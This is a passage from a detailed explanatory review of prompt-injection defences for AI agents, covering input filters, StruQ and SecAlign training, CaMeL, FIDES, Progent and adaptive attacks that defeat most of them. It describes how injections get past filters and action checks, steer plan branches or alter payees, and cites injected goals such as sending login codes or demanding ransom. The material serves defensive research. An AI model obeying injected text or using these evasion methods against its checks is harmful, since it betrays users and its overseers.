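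A second filter would help if the two made independent mistakes. If each detected 95% of injections, only about one attack in 400 would get past both, though false alarms would roughly double. But filters trained on similar attacks are likely to miss the same ones, and Nasr and colleagues still got attacks past several filters used together.

The 95% detection rate also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Once an attacker finds a wording that gets past the detector, the detection rate for that wording may be close to zero.

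### The cost of blocking

Filters can also disrupt the user's task when their alarms are correct. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an email, and the email also contains an injection. Removing the email stops the attack, but the agent no longer has the amount or the account number. The agent can lose other messages too, because the detectors that He and colleagues tested, including PromptGuard, discard the whole tool result when they flag it. If one tool call returns 20 emails, an injection in one of them can make the agent lose all 20.

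He and colleagues measured the effect on 420 AgentDojo pairs, again with Qwen3-4B. The attack that imitates chat markup succeeded in only one of 420 runs (0.24%) against the agent with PromptGuard, compared with 46% against the undefended agent. However, the protected agent completed only 16% of user tasks under this attack, about half the 32% that it completed with no defence. The 32% may include runs in which the agent also did what the attacker wanted. When there was no attack, the agent completed 64% of tasks with PromptGuard and 62% without, so the defence reduced task completion only when the agent was under attack.

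This is one attack on one small model, and the size of the loss will vary. However, any filter that throws out a whole tool result lets an attacker sabotage a task by triggering the filter, even if no hijacking succeeds. Removing only the injected sentences would save most of the data, but the filter would then have to find exactly where the injection starts and ends.

### Checking proposed actions

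A filter can instead check an action after the agent proposes it. The filter can then compare the action with the user's request, which a classifier reading a single email does not have. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes an open-source package of safeguards that includes both types of filter. PromptGuard 2 scans the input, and AlignmentCheck uses a language model to inspect the agent's written reasoning for signs that untrusted data has influenced it.

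MELON checks an agent's actions by running the agent twice. It records every tool call in the first run, which is normal. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results from the first. Writing a summary doesn't require transferring money, for example, so if the same transfer appears in both runs, the tool results probably caused it, and MELON flags them as an injection.

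In tests by He and colleagues, MELON reduced the average attack success rate on Qwen3-4B from 33% to 4%, but it also lowered benign utility from 62% to 55% and made runs take 2 to 3.5 times as long. They suggest that MELON can block legitimate tool calls that depend on the data an agent reads. For example, when a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list, its tool calls should depend on what the list says.

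Nasr and colleagues showed that MELON misses injections that take effect only when the user's real request is present. MELON also has nothing to compare if the attacker only changes the account number on an invoice the user has asked the agent to pay, because summarising the invoice involves no payment.

AlignmentCheck and MELON are close to system-level defences, because they can block an action after an injection has already fooled the agent. Their weakness is that, unlike a refund cap, they still depend on how a language model responds to the attacker's text.

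### StruQ

Prompts and filters leave the agent's model unchanged. StruQ, short for "structured queries", retrains the model and also changes the software that prepares its input. The developer's program supplies the trusted instruction and the untrusted data separately, and the input then goes through three steps:

1. The software deletes from the data anything that matches the separators StruQ uses. It repeats this until nothing matches, because a deletion can join the text on either side into a new separator.
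2. It combines the instruction and the data, marking each with separators made of reserved tokens. The filter keeps anyone who writes only the data from producing these tokens.
3. The model, which has learned to follow instructions only in the trusted part, writes a response.

The first two steps resemble a parameterised query, since they keep data from being marked as the trusted part of the prompt. The third step is not guaranteed to work, because the model learns what the separators mean only through training.

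That training is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to make the correct responses to a set of example inputs more probable. Chen and colleagues started with versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. Half the training examples were ordinary. In a quarter, the data ended with an extra instruction, and in the last quarter it contained a fake response followed by an extra instruction. Examples that had no data stayed as they were. The correct response always followed the trusted instruction and ignored any extra one.

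The extra instructions came from the same collection as the trusted ones, so the model couldn't tell them apart by topic or style and had to rely on their position. Chen and colleagues think an earlier defence, BIPIA, may have been less effective because its injected instructions came from a different source than its trusted ones. A model could do well on BIPIA's training examples by learning to ignore that kind of instruction wherever it appeared.

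In tests, StruQ held the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less, and that of attacks using imitation separators to 1% or less. The quality of the models' ordinary responses barely changed. StruQ was less effective against attacks that a program had optimised for each example, one of which still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama-7B. Chen and colleagues attribute this weakness to such programs fitting the injection to the user's request. StruQ's training had paired instructions at random, so the model had seen few injections that looked like part of the task.

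StruQ also requires data to be labelled separately from instructions. A program that fetches web pages can label them as data, but someone who pastes an email and a question into a chatbot usually won't label either. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their claims to programs that call a model directly, and exclude chatbots.

### SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

StruQ's training raises the probability of the correct response but never shows the model an incorrect one. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argues that making one response more likely may do little to make a particular bad one less likely, because a language model can produce an enormous number of responses.

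SecAlign therefore trains on three items at a time: an input x that contains an injection, a desirable response y₁ that follows the trusted instruction, and an undesirable response y₂ that follows the injection. Producing these items takes no human labelling, because an existing dataset already contains both responses. If one example in the dataset asks for a summary of a review and another asks for the capital of France, a program adds the question about France to the end of the review. The summary is then y₁ and "Paris" is y₂.

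The training objective is to make the model favour y₁ over y₂ by a wider margin than it did before. SecAlign uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to input x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy made before this training began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1. At the start, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubled the probability of y₁ and cut that of y₂ to a hundredth of its original value, the loss would fall to about 0.46. The comparison with the frozen copy makes it less likely that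 the model will change too much and lose its other abilities.

The change had the intended effect on Llama-7B. StruQ reduced the average log probability of the undesirable response to −140, and SecAlign reduced it to −300. No handwritten attack succeeded against any of the five SecAlign models, and optimised attacks succeeded much less often than against StruQ. Some of the protection may come from a filter rather than the training, since SecAlign, like StruQ, removes special tokens from the data, as *May I have your Attention?* (2025) points out.

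These tests provide little evidence about agents. Chen and colleagues used 208 short examples and counted an attack as successful only if the response began with a particular word. The model had no tools, and the injected instruction usually had nothing to do with the user's request.

Meta-SecAlign applies an improved form of the same preference training to larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters, and focuses more on agents. Its prompt format has a separate role for untrusted input, and the software around the agent must put tool results there. He and colleagues tested the version based on Llama 3.1 8B. Their five static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, compared with 13% for the ordinary model. But benign utility was 30% instead of 40%, a larger loss than SecAlign's tests on short examples would suggest. Other differences between the two models could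 account for some of the gap.

Separate message roles don't guarantee that a model will resist hijacking. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks developer and user messages above tool output, but the same five attacks succeeded against it 47% of the time on average.

The training examples in StruQ and SecAlign also treat every instruction in the data as hostile, so the model gets no practice at recognising those the user has endorsed, such as the items on a to-do list.

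### Assumptions and gaps

None of these defences checks whether data is true, so a wrong account number on an otherwise ordinary invoice can get past them all. Their other gaps result from the assumptions behind each defence.

| Defence | Assumption | Coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | The model will respect marks that show where text came from | Simple commands in documents; forged marks, if the real ones are random | Injections that the model follows despite the marks |
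| Prompt Sandwiching | Injections work by distracting the model from the request | Attacks that pretend the user's task is over | Injections that pose as a step in the user's task |
| Input classifier, such as PromptGuard | Injections resemble known attacks | Familiar attack wording and fake chat markup | Injections that look like ordinary messages; loss of data that the task needs |
| Action check, such as AlignmentCheck or MELON | Hijacking shows in the agent's reasoning or tool calls | Actions that the user's request doesn't explain | Changed details within an action the user requested; injections that stay inactive during the check |
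| StruQ | Software can separate instructions from data, and the model has learned to respect the separation | Forged separators and most handwritten injections | Injections that fit the user's task; chatbots |
| SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign | A preference learned from simple injections extends to others | Handwritten injections and some optimised ones | Injections unlike those in training; tasks in which the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the data |

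## Defences that limit what a hijacked agent can do

The simplest system-level defences, such as a refund cap, apply the same limit every time. More elaborate ones set limits for each request, so that an agent can send email only when its user has asked it to.

### Separating planning from reading

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which splits an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but untrusted text goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools. When the quarantined model writes a summary, ordinary software stores it under a name such as summary_1, and the privileged model can call a tool to send summary_1 without reading its contents. Two later designs, CaMeL and FIDES, build on this pattern, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes.

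*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a particular employee. An injection in the notes reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. But if the user asks the agent to send the summary to whoever chaired the meeting, the address has to come from the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can then put in a different address, and the agent will send the summary to the wrong person.

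### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a 2025 design from Google DeepMind whose lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, also led the work on AgentDojo. It adds a way of tracking data to the dual-LLM pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan in advance, as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
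2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value that depends on others inherits their labels.
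5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies it.

CaMeL's guarantee has two parts. Let P be the plan, which the privileged model writes from the user's request and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of the tools. Let d be the untrusted data the agent meets while running P. Then, for every possible d,

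sequence of tool calls(P, d) ∈ sequences that P allows

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can't add a step to the plan, but it can determine which branch the interpreter takes, for example when the plan includes a second hotel to book if the first is full. Control-flow integrity doesn't restrict a call's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. The other part of the guarantee restricts them by allowing a call to run only if its arguments and their labels satisfy the developer's policy.

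Both parts depend on the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions being trustworthy. The interpreter also has to work correctly, and the developer has to label sources properly and write policies that forbid harmful calls. CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the quarantined model will read a document correctly or that the plan will be good.

Planning in advance makes some tasks harder. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact output format to every tool description. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the CaMeL paper's results for OpenAI's o3 model on AgentDojo under attack, in which the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. CaMeL also used almost three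 times as many tokens.

CaMeL lowered task success more in other tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tried it on 112 multi-step professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists. Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The researchers set no policies, and adding them could have blocked more tasks.

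### Paying the bill in an email

Suppose a user selects an email and tells a CaMeL agent to pay the bill in it. The privileged model might write this plan:

```
email = read_email(selected_message)
bill = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email)
send_money(to=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, the instruction may well fool the quarantined model, but the plan has no step that forwards anything. The account number and the amount are harder to protect because they have to come from the email. The interpreter therefore labels them as untrusted, and the policy for send_money determines whether the payment can go ahead.

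Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample policy that forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount derives from untrusted data. This stops attackers from getting money by sending false bills, but it also stops the agent from paying the electricity company.

The policy can instead treat the email as trusted, perhaps only if the mail server has authenticated the sender's address. Genuine bills then go through without delay, but so does a false bill from anyone who passes that check, such as a thief who has broken into a supplier's mailbox.

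A third policy is to show the user the account number and amount and ask for approval. This stops a false bill only if the user knows the right account number or looks it up. It also takes up time the user hoped to save by having an agent.

Blocking and trusting are the two extremes of the trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved for emails that look the same whether or not they are legitimate. Asking the user can do better than both if the user knows something that isn't in the email. A record of past payments can also help, so a developer could let the agent pay familiar accounts up to a limit and ask the user about any other payment.

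| Policy | Genuine bill, familiar account | Genuine bill, new account | False bill, attacker's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| Trust the email | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Always ask | Paid after a check | Paid after a check | Paid if the user misses it |
| Pay familiar accounts, ask about others | Paid at once | Paid after a check | Paid if the user misses it |

Asking only about new accounts doesn't help a user who approves without looking, but users who get fewer questions have more reason to look.

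### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives data two labels. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result inherits the restrictions on all its sources. Anything based partly on untrusted data is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a text based on both.

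Policies then use the labels to decide what the agent may do. One rule allows a consequential action only if the agent chose the action and its arguments based on trusted data. Another allows the agent to send information only to people with permission to read it. Developers can relax a rule for particular arguments. For example, they can let the body of a message draw on a web search but still require the recipient to come from a trusted source.

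FIDES's planner chooses one action at a time, like an ordinary agent, whereas CaMeL writes a whole plan in advance. If a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores the data under a name and shows the planner only the name. The planner can open the data when it needs to, but the software then treats everything the planner does afterwards as based on untrusted data, so the policy will block most consequential actions.

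To avoid this, the planner can ask a question of a quarantined model that can only answer yes or no, such as whether any of three emails contains a meeting request. The answer carries at most one bit of information, too little to hold an injected instruction. The developer can therefore let the planner act on it, although an attacker can still make the answer wrong.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a static attack. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. AgentDojo's own programs counted three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues excluded these after inspecting them. The successes they excluded across the whole test included messages that the policies permitted and attacks that only changed text.

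They also labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo injection used it. Developers outside a benchmark don't have a list of the fields that attacks will use, so the zero result is evidence only that the checks work when the labels are right.

The checks had a large effect on benign utility:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
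|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data recovered part of the loss in all but the travel tasks. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow even after the agent has read untrusted data, so hiding it brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden data. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Even a better model can't recover all of the banking tasks, because many require the agent to read a file and follow what it says, as with the bill, and the policy deliberately blocks the payment.

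### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the sequence of actions needed to complete it depends on the data. They classify 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as data-dependent, along with 10% of its travel tasks, 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks.

A CaMeL plan can include branches for such a task, but only those that the privileged model wrote in advance. The model can't write them for a request to carry out everything on a to-do list, because the list could call for any action. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, picked out six open-ended tasks in AgentDojo and found that an agent with CaMeL completed none of them. The sample is small and was chosen by a competitor, but the failure is what one would expect from CaMeL's design.

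AgentDojo may make this problem look smaller than it is. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing benchmarks for lacking open-ended tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. Its benchmark has 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, programming and daily life, with 560 injection cases. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT had trouble assigning suitable policies in AgentDyn's tests and blocked legitimate actions.

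### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and lets the agent's permissions change as it works. The program compares every tool call with a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Progent is easier to add to an existing product than CaMeL because it doesn't require a new kind of agent.

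A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. It can then propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules would allow, Progent accepts the change automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones don't. If they would, somebody has to approve the change, so an injection that fools the rule-writing model can't give the agent new permissions without that approval.

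Shi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose user tells it to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This change needs approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name, and this limit takes effect at once. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox. To do so, the agent would need a new permission to send email, which the approver can refuse.

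On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and had little effect on utility. When Progent did not update its initial rules, the rate was 2.5%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% with the software set to approve every request for new permissions, to simulate a careless user. In that setting, only the rule-writing model's judgement keeps a malicious call off the list, so the figure doesn't measure Progent's guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

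Progent can also accept the wrong payee in the bill example without breaking its guarantee. If the initial rules allow payment to any account, because the payee is unknown until the agent reads the bill, then limiting payments to the account in the email only removes permissions. Progent makes that change automatically, even if the account belongs to the attacker. Stricter initial rules would allow only reading the email, and the user would then have to approve the payment. Progent doesn't track where an argument came from, so it can't distinguish an account number the user typed from one that arrived in an email.

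### Tests by other researchers

Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent in June 2026 with an injection designed to fool the model that writes Progent's rules. The injection presented the attacker's action as a harmless step that somebody had already authorised. They used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the rule writer, and repeated the study three times on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings.

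| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one, but this may be because the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the injection sound harmless to the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow it. Trying the adaptive attack on an undefended agent would have helped to test this, but they didn't do so. They also didn't try an attack that uses only permitted tools. They describe the results as preliminary and "Not peer-reviewed", and their company builds security products on the same approach. Progent also reduced the agent's average utility under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15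 times as many language model calls per task.

*AutoDojo* provides somewhat stronger support. Five defences had nearly stopped the static attack, and the paper's automated attacker did better than that attack against all of them except Progent.

*The Devil is in the Context* reports a test of CaMeL and other defences on newly generated cases. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, the lowest rate of any defence tested. But the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 90% with a filter called PromptArmor, which allowed 7.5% of attacks. On a selection of existing cases, no attack succeeded against any agent, even the undefended one, so those cases couldn't show any difference between the defences.

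### The Rule of Two and sandboxing

Some limits need no labels or rule-writing model. Meta's Rule of Two, which the company published in October 2025, is a guideline about which capabilities an agent can safely combine. Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of the following:

- process untrusted input
- access private data or sensitive systems
- change things or communicate with the outside world

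An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The bill-paying agent needs all three, because it reads an email that a stranger may have written, has access to a bank account and moves money. To follow the rule, a developer could have the agent prepare the payment and leave the user to send it.

The rule is easy to apply but coarse. An agent with no private data that reads web pages and edits a public wiki would comply, yet an injection could make it fill the wiki with an attacker's text. The rule also puts marking an email as read in the same category as emptying a bank account, because both change things.

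A sandbox is a closed environment, such as a virtual machine, that isolates a program from the rest of a computer. Some systems give an agent its own virtual machine or container with minimal privileges when it operates a desktop, according to *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's response to CAISI's request for information. A hijacked agent in such a sandbox could damage the files there but not those on the user's own computer.

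This protection works only if everything the agent can use is inside the sandbox or behind a check. In the open-source assistant OpenClaw, for example, plugins run inside the central program and inherit its privileges. A sandbox also can't prevent harm through a connection the developer opened deliberately. The bill-paying agent needs a connection to the bank, and it would use that same connection to pay the wrong account.

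### User confirmation

Nearly all these designs rely on the user to decide when the software can't. Costa and colleagues warn that this can cause fatigue and give attackers a chance to deceive the user. In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 10,000 requests for approval, ten of which result from injections. If the user reads one request in ten, rejects any malicious ones they read, and approves the rest unread, they will approve nine of the ten malicious requests on average. If better policies cut the total to 500, still including all ten, and the user reads nine in ten, they will approve only one on average.

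Progent's 6% figure is encouraging, but it is a share of rule changes, so the number of interruptions also depends on how often the rules change. The 0% attack success rate with human review came from a reviewer whose job was to remove inappropriate rules, and an ordinary user in a hurry may do worse.

If the agent writes the explanation the user sees, an injection can influence it. The user may then read, for example, that an account number is new because of a routine change of bank. Ordinary software could instead show the account number and whether the user has paid it before.

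### Harm without a forbidden action

An attacker may succeed without any action that the policy forbids. In the competition scenario about urgent emails, a CaMeL plan would fetch the inbox and have the quarantined model list the urgent messages. The injection couldn't mark the deadline email as read, because the plan has no such step. But it could still cause the quarantined model to leave that email off the list, and the user would miss the deadline. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks that only change text.

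Attackers can also influence which permitted action an agent chooses. If a user asks an agent to buy the best of several kettles, a false review could make it choose the attacker's product, and Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop this. In CaMeL, an attacker can similarly choose which branch of the plan runs. If the plan pays an invoice immediately when it is overdue and otherwise waits for approval, the attacker can avoid the approval step by writing that the invoice is overdue.

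Private information can leak through permitted actions too. Suppose an agent visits a particular website only if a medical test in the user's records was positive. The site's owner can learn the result from the visit, even though the agent never sends it. FIDES doesn't prevent these leaks, because Costa and colleagues judged that a rule strict enough to do so would block too much ordinary work. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system.

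### Wrong labels and policies

The software enforces a policy even when the policy is mistaken. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user may paste in text from an attacker, which the system will treat as the user's own request. They add that, in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

Some mistakes only stop the agent from working. CaMeL checks its policy just before each call, so a plan that breaks a rule in its last step can run for a long time before it fails. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before anything runs and has the privileged model repair it if necessary. It can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. These checks still depend on someone writing the right rules.

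Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, put an injection in a database of job applicants, and asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted but included it in its instructions to the messaging agent. Although each agent followed its own plan, the messaging agent took the whole text for its user's request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

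Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with multi-CaMeL. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so these attacks can't measure how much either design would protect an agent running on that model.

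## Experiments that attack published defences adaptively

To find out how much protection a defence adds, researchers have to write new attacks for the system they are testing, and these usually succeed far more often than existing attacks.

### New attacks on a resistant model

CAISI's experiments, published in January 2025, tested the resistance of a model itself, not a separate defence. The model was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK government's AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, then measured them on workspace tasks they had held back. The success rate rose from 11% with existing attacks to 81% with the new ones. Holding tasks back matters because an injection tuned to one request might fail on all the others.

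The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking settings, although the red-teamers had developed them only for the workspace. CAISI took this as a sign that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of an agent's environment. Attacks on later models don't always transfer as well to new settings. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a program optimised injections against OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks from three settings, and none of the injections worked in the travel setting, which was not one of the three.

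Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 81% is now only a historical measure of vulnerability. The gap between 11% and 81% is still useful evidence about testing, though it comes from one model and one skilled team.

### Why success by task matters

CAISI also looked at how success varied between five injection tasks:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
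- sending a stranger one of the user's two-factor login codes
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet that day
- emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand

The average success rate was 57%, but rates for individual tasks differed widely. The malicious script had a high success rate, and running such a script can give an attacker control of the user's computer. File theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than the harmless email.

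An average gives all five tasks equal weight. Suppose one agent always sends the harmless email and never runs the script, while another does the opposite. Both have an average of 50% over the two tasks, but only the second is dangerous. If task i succeeds with probability pᵢ and does harm hᵢ, an attacker who tries every task once can expect to do

total harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

and nobody can work this out from the average of the p's. Real attackers also choose their task. Someone who wants a ransom won't waste attempts on harmless emails, so adding easy, harmless tasks to a test raises the average without making the agent any more dangerous.

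When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%, and the rates for individual tasks changed considerably. An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt may therefore still be worth trying if further attempts are free.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. The 14 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, and Nasr and colleagues are on the programme of USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. All their attacks follow the same cycle of proposing an injection, scoring the result, selecting the best attempts and updating the method. They used four kinds:

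- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of token would make the attacker's desired response more likely.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to attack. The model sees how the defended system responds, revises its text over five rounds and learns from its scores.
- Search attacks keep a varied pool of the best attempts so far and have a language model rewrite them, with up to 800 queries for each scenario.
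- Human attackers took part in an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they expected to work best. They also checked the successes by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, for example, the trained attacker learned to get high scores just by repeating the phrase that the attack was meant to make the model produce.

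Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of their designers had reported rates near zero. However, these results combine jailbreaks with hijacking. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, so reinforcement learning's success rates of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers don't measure hijacking.

The other ten defences target prompt injection, but the tests of StruQ and DataSentinel didn't involve an agent with tools. StruQ failed every time the attacker tried to make the model produce a fixed phrase. DataSentinel failed every time the attacker tried to make the model do a different classification task from the one requested, such as detecting spam instead of judging sentiment. Nasr and colleagues tested the remaining eight defences on agents, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the workspace,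 Slack and travel settings. One of the eight, Meta-SecAlign, is itself a model. The table gives results for the other seven, which can protect any model.

| Defence | Static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack on GPT-5 Mini | Benign utility of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
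| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

### Prompting and training

Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting used with Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained against injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting offered little protection even against the static attack, cutting its success rate only from 30% to 28%.

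GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, is an exception to the adaptive figure. The static attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. This suggests that Spotlighting helped, although each figure comes from a single search per scenario, and results vary a lot between searches. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have brought a high success rate here too, but they didn't try one.

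Meta-SecAlign's designers, who made it by training Llama 3.3 70B, had reported that AgentDojo's static attack succeeded against it 2% of the time. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 100% of the time against the original Llama. The training did make attacks harder to find. In scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before its first success was 37 for Meta-SecAlign and 14 for the original Llama, but that difference matters little to an attacker who can automate queries.

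Narisetty and colleagues summarise two other studies that had similar results against the earlier trained defences, StruQ and SecAlign. In one, on two benchmarks, an optimised attack scored at least 0.80 out of 1 against StruQ, and 0.88 and 0.46 against SecAlign. In the other, attacks tailored to the models' architecture succeeded on up to 85–95% of prompts that the attacker hadn't seen.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to early work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave no lasting protection, but creating new attacks during training helped. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RETA, which trains a model against a simulated attacker. The paper reports that each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on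 two models. These rates are much lower than Meta-SecAlign's, but RETA's designers ran the tests, and the attacks had no access to the model's internals.

### Filters and hidden checks

PIGuard held up best of the four filters, but the search attack still succeeded against it 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. PIGuard also cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's benign utility from 74% to 39%. Protect AI reduced utility by the same amount and gave less protection. PromptGuard barely reduced utility but did little to stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if someone adjusted it to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

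The researchers gave the search attack on these filters each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, and an outsider wouldn't normally see the score. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, a search attack succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with exact knowledge of how it worked.

### People compared with programs

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares the combined results of hundreds of people with one run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

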